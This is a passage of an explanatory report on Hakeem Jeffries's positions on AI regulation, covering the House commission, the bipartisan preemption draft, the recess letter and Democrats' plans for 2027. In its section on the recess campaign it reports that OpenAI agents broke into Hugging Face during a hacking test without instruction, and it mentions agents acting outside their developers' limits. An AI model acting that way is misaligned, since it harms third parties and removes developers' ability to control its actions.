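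The dispute about the co-chairs was part of a wider argument about how Democrats should approach AI. Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Progressive Caucus, had a bill against companies using algorithms to set prices. An adviser to a progressive House member told Axios that many Democrats in Congress saw AI and the cost of living as winning issues. Mikie Sherrill and Abigail Spanberger had criticised data centres in their successful 2025 campaigns for governor of New Jersey and Virginia.

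Others worried about looking hostile to technology. One House Democratic aide told Axios that simply condemning data centres carried "equal political risk". Some Democrats may also have feared losing more support in Silicon Valley, where much of the industry had moved towards Trump.

Steidler cited a 2025 survey by a Democratic consulting firm in which 68 percent of respondents thought the technology industry's innovations strengthened the economy. This is compatible with the Demand Progress poll, since people can like the industry's products and still want their state to regulate it. In early 2026, Jeffries's statements and choice of co-chairs put him closer to the industry-friendly side, though he had not ruled out strict rules.

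### The Great American AI Act

The commission's first big decision was about the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For example, it would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

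Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards.

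So the draft met at least the minimum Lieu had set in December, because it offered something in place of state law. Critics still thought it was a bad exchange. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. That worry is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly, although the three-year limit makes it less serious. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the ACLU also opposed preemption. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject it, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026).

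The commission's co-chairs rejected the draft on the day it came out. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. The rejection suggests that the commission did not simply do the industry's bidding. But the statement did not mention preemption, so it fell short of the clear opposition the Labor Caucus had asked for. Lieu's later explanation was that the draft left out too many issues.

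Lieu also said that the commission's statement "only speaks for itself", and not for the party's leaders or the caucus, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Jeffries had therefore not formally rejected the draft. Republican leaders had not embraced it. Scalise preferred to wait for a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Johnson said that he had not reviewed the proposal, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung of the technology think tank TechFreedom concluded that preemption would need a compromise between the parties.

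Two days before the draft appeared, Jeffries had similarly said at a CNBC event that AI legislation had to be "bipartisan and thoughtful and as comprehensive as possible" (Office of the House Democratic Leader, *Leader Jeffries at CNBC CEO Summit*, 2026). He believed that House Republicans "were ordered to kill" the joint task force because Trump wanted to dominate the issue, though he offered no evidence of an order. He said Democrats would try to resume the bipartisan work in the next Congress. He did not discuss state laws in the excerpts his office published.

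### What the commission produced

The commission's best-documented activity in 2026 was a two-day trip its three co-chairs took to the San Francisco Bay Area in the spring. They met researchers, company representatives, labour experts and state officials, and visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Stanford and a community college, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026). Gottheimer said they came back with a clearer idea of what a federal framework should look like, but he did not describe it. The commission had been due to hold its first meeting with Jeffries on January 8, the date of the advocacy groups' letter.

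Lieu introduced a substantial AI bill this Congress, the American Leadership in AI Act, but it was not a product of the commission. He wrote it with Obernolte and based it on the task force's work (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps. Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). The commission also did not produce the September letter that Lieu and Trahan helped lead, in which 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

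In June, Lieu promised that the commission would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority. Democrats won that majority, but as of early December 2026 the commission did not appear to have published a framework, a report or a bill of its own.

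## What Jeffries has said about AI's dangers and how to regulate it

The commission has not yet issued a framework, so Jeffries's own statements are the best guide to what he would do about AI as speaker. Until 2026, he mostly praised American leadership in AI and warned about people who might misuse it. In September 2026, he began to warn about the pace of development and about AI systems acting outside their developers' control, but he still has not said which law he wants.

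### The "bad actors" years

When the task force began in February 2024, Jeffries said in a release from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson that "certain guardrails must be put in place to protect the American people". He said Congress also had to keep the country ahead while "preventing bad actors from exploiting this evolving technology". When the task force delivered its report that December, he wanted "appropriate guardrails" against bad actors, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries.

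He came closest to describing these people in February 2025, when he said at an event that Axios (2025) covered that they were manipulating AI "to benefit their pocketbooks" or to damage the American people. He added that Lieu would continue to lead House Democrats' work on AI. His December 2025 statement on the new commission was close to the 2024 wording, though he now acknowledged that people "understandably have questions about how AI will affect their lives" (Office of Zoe Lofgren).

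This way of describing the danger affects who the law would restrict. If the problem is a fraudster using a cloned voice, Congress can punish the fraudster and ask little of the company that built the software. Both parties and most of the industry can support that, which probably helps explain why Jeffries kept the phrase for so long.

### Trump's deepfakes of Jeffries

Jeffries has been a target of AI misuse himself. On September 29, 2025, he and Schumer met Trump at the White House about an approaching government shutdown. That evening Trump posted a deepfake that showed Jeffries in a sombrero and a false moustache and made Schumer appear to say that Democrats wanted to give undocumented immigrants free health care in return for their votes.

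Jeffries replied online that "bigotry will get you nowhere", and the next day he told Trump to "say it to my face". Trump then posted a second video, adding the sombrero to a television interview in which Jeffries had criticised the first.

In these replies, Jeffries attacked the videos as racist and went back to arguing about health care, the main issue in the shutdown, without asking for a law on deepfakes. That December, in the commission's launch announcement, Lieu did connect deepfakes to AI policy by listing "spreading harmful deepfake videos" among the Trump administration's failings. Jeffries's statement in the same announcement did not mention deepfakes.

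There are decent reasons for not asking. The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, and a law against mocking politicians would face First Amendment objections. Viewers were unlikely to think the sombrero was real. The fake Schumer speech is harder to excuse, because some viewers could have believed it. A law could require labels on such videos, but a federal judge had struck down a California law on election deepfakes that August.

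### From misuse to slowing down

In February 2026, Jeffries sided with Anthropic against the Trump administration in a dispute over the Pentagon's use of AI. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and the administration moved to punish the company. In the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration's Attack on Civil Liberties* (2026), Jeffries said that Anthropic had "courageously pushed back" against an invasion of privacy. He promised that House Democrats would protect Americans' privacy, but he did not propose a limit on military AI or mention autonomous weapons.

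At the CNBC event in June, Jeffries said the public was turning against AI because of worries about data centres and jobs and a feeling that "it's moving so fast", according to excerpts from the Office of the House Democratic Leader. He did not say whether he shared these worries. He also criticised an executive order on AI that Trump had issued that day as "incomplete" and "voluntary", and said Congress would have to act.

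In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote publicly that the industry understood the potential risks but was moving ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). He said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

On ABC's *This Week* on September 13, Jeffries called on Congress to take "decisive action now" to "slow down the pace of development", so as to protect Americans and make sure AI was "proceeding safely", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Two days later, Prior (2026), in *Hakeem Jeffries Calls On Congress To Act 'Immediately' On AI Regulation*, reported another call for urgent action.

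This was a real change, because a slowdown would restrict every developer it covered, including careful ones that a rule against misuse would not affect.

The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and caution about AI was popular. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) cites a June finding by the Pew Research Center that 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But Jeffries already knew the public mood in June and had not called for a slowdown. Since then, Coxon had spoken out, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves called for slower development. Jeffries cited "the CEOs" in the interview, and their support made it much harder to dismiss the idea as hostile to technology.

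Jeffries did not say how a slowdown would work, how long it should last, or what would happen if Chinese developers carried on. Congress could make companies wait before they release a model, limit the computing power they use to train one, or restrict new data centres. A waiting period would still let a company build a more dangerous model and use it internally. A limit on computing power might prevent that, but someone would have to set the limit and check that companies kept to it.

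### The recess letter and the Hugging Face breach

Jeffries told ABC that AI would be a "high priority" at a caucus meeting on September 15. The next day, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, wrote to Johnson asking him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides, both of California, led the letter with Lieu and Trahan. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead, as Stan reported.

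Beyer, Jacobs, Lieu and Trahan also held a press conference on September 16 and wrote to both Johnson and Jeffries. All four said voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough. Beyer said that "many of us in both parties" wanted their leaders to take the subject seriously before Congress left.

On September 17, as the House was leaving, Jeffries appeared with his deputy Katherine Clark and caucus chair Pete Aguilar to press Republicans to stay. Clark called AI "an American issue" and "a global issue". Jeffries described the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

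OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the breach does not fit the language Jeffries had used since 2024, and a law that only punished people for misusing AI would have done little about it. Of everything Jeffries cited that autumn, the breach was probably the best argument for putting duties on developers.

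The recess campaign was unlikely to work because Johnson had little reason to give Democrats a month of AI votes before an election. But the letter showed how many Democrats were willing to make the request publicly.

### The White House pact

Johnson and Trump instead wanted AI companies to police themselves. On September 29, after meeting more than a dozen technology executives at the White House, Trump said that "there should be tremendous self-regulation". Johnson promised "robust internal controls" with internal and external review, and spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the voluntary standards, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

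Jeffries told reporters that the agreement was "entirely unenforceable" and let the industry "police itself", according to *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety* (Prior, 2026). He said Republicans wanted "no regulation", which he called "the height of irresponsibility". He again pointed to AI agents that had acted outside the limits their developers set, and he wanted Congress to act before the session ended.

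He was mostly right about enforcement. A company that breaks a moral promise to the president has not broken a law. "Entirely" may be a little strong, since the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads the public about its practices. But that would depend on what the company had said publicly and whether the commission under Trump wanted to bring the case.

Jeffries's language about the task force also grew stronger. In December 2025 he said Republicans had "abandoned" it, and by September 30 he was saying they had "detonated" it and endangered Americans' health and safety. That is an exaggeration, because Johnson let the joint effort lapse after the task force had finished its report, and Jeffries has not shown that this made anyone less safe.

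### Did Jeffries name a bill?

On the day of the ABC interview, Benson (2026) complained in *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI* that Jeffries had offered no bill, framework or details. "A meeting about a meeting is not a plan," he wrote of the promised caucus discussion.

Benson's charge is true of Jeffries, who named no bill in the remarks that ABC News reported, in his office's excerpts from the June event or in his reported comments on the White House pact. But Benson was wrong to argue that the public would have seen draft language by then if Democrats were serious about AI. Lieu had introduced a bill with Obernolte, and Trahan had one called the FRONTIER Act. "We have legislative proposals ready," Trahan said that week.

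Jeffries did not publicly endorse any of the available bills. Party leaders often wait for committees and members to settle their differences, and an early endorsement could have made a bill harder for Republicans to support. Those reasons are less convincing because he was also asking Congress to act immediately.

His colleagues have been more specific, and they want quite different things:

- **Trahan** plans a bill requiring independent experts to test leading AI models against safety standards, and another making clear that companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully.
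- **Casar** introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine *Reason*.
- **Lofgren**, who is seeking to chair the Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

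The details of Trahan's and Lofgren's plans come from a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

Trahan's testing bill best fits Jeffries's objection to self-policing, because someone other than the developer would judge the model. Whether the bill slowed development would depend on what happened to models that failed. If developers could release them anyway, the bill would mainly publicize the failures. Her liability bill would matter in cases like the Hugging Face breach, where a company might argue that it never intended what its agents did.

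Casar's proposal is the clearest example of slowing AI down, since it would ban a particular kind of research. The ban would be difficult to write because AI already produces much of the leading companies' code, so Congress would have to define where ordinary assistance ends and self-improvement begins. Jeffries does not appear to have supported or rejected the ban.

Lofgren's phrase could describe almost any AI law, but her actions are a little more informative. In October, she and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. The request is useful, but the companies could decline it without much risk before January.

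### Caucus Pulse and the technology donors

On November 19, the day after House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker, The Washington Sun reported that one of his staffers had built an AI program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Claude. The newspaper found the source code in a public repository. The program had gone through 114,647 posts on X over about six weeks, mostly from House members and journalists. It tracked factions in the caucus, logged which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks, and wrote one-liners for him to use against Republicans, according to Mesa.

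In September, after Coxon's warning, the program generated a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". The memo also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon's concerns, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats.

Jeffries's office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. A spokesperson called it "a short-lived experiment with AI in a personal capacity" and said the staffer had used no official resources. The office also said it had spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025, and that House rules allow this.

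Jeffries's behaviour is fairly weak evidence either way. The memo recommended not naming a bill, and he named none that autumn, but he had not named one earlier in the year either. He also called for a slowdown just after Coxon's warning, which is roughly what the memo advised against. A politician can also use AI and still want to regulate it, and in June Jeffries had openly said that Democrats should use it to reach voters. The reasoning about donations is more awkward, because critics of the party already suspected it.

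Truthout, a progressive news site, raised the question of money by presenting Jeffries's warnings alongside donations of $150,000 from executives at Anduril, which makes military technology, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir, which sells data software to governments. The Palantir donation equals the most one person could give a national party committee in a year, so it may have gone to the party rather than Jeffries's campaign.

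These donations do not show that anyone bought his position. Anduril and Palantir sell mainly to governments, and Jeffries had criticized the Pentagon over surveillance in February. The donations are a better reason to watch what he does on military AI, where he has proposed very little.

### Plans for January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. According to the Reuters report, they plan bills to protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centres, along with Trahan's proposals on testing and liability. Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, has named energy costs as a priority. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.

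Jeffries's own commitments are more general. He promised in June to resume the bipartisan process, and he has called for action that does not depend on companies' goodwill. In late September he named affordability and accountability as his top priorities for a Democratic House, according to PBS News' *Affordability and accountability top priorities if Democrats take House, Jeffries says* (2026). Bills on data centres could come under affordability and hearings with AI executives under accountability, and he could pursue either without settling what slowing down means.

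As speaker, Jeffries could bring an AI bill to a vote without Johnson's consent. Getting it past Trump would be much harder, because Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules and has called warnings about AI's dangers a hoax. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, also expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With a little over 250 Democrats, Jeffries would need somewhat fewer than 40 House Republicans. That looks out of reach for a party-line bill but at least imaginable for a narrow one on testing, especially after a serious accident.

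Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption. Trump could still veto it, but he would be blocking a bill he needed. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Hearings are the easiest place to start, because House committees can compel executives to testify without the Senate's agreement or Trump's signature.
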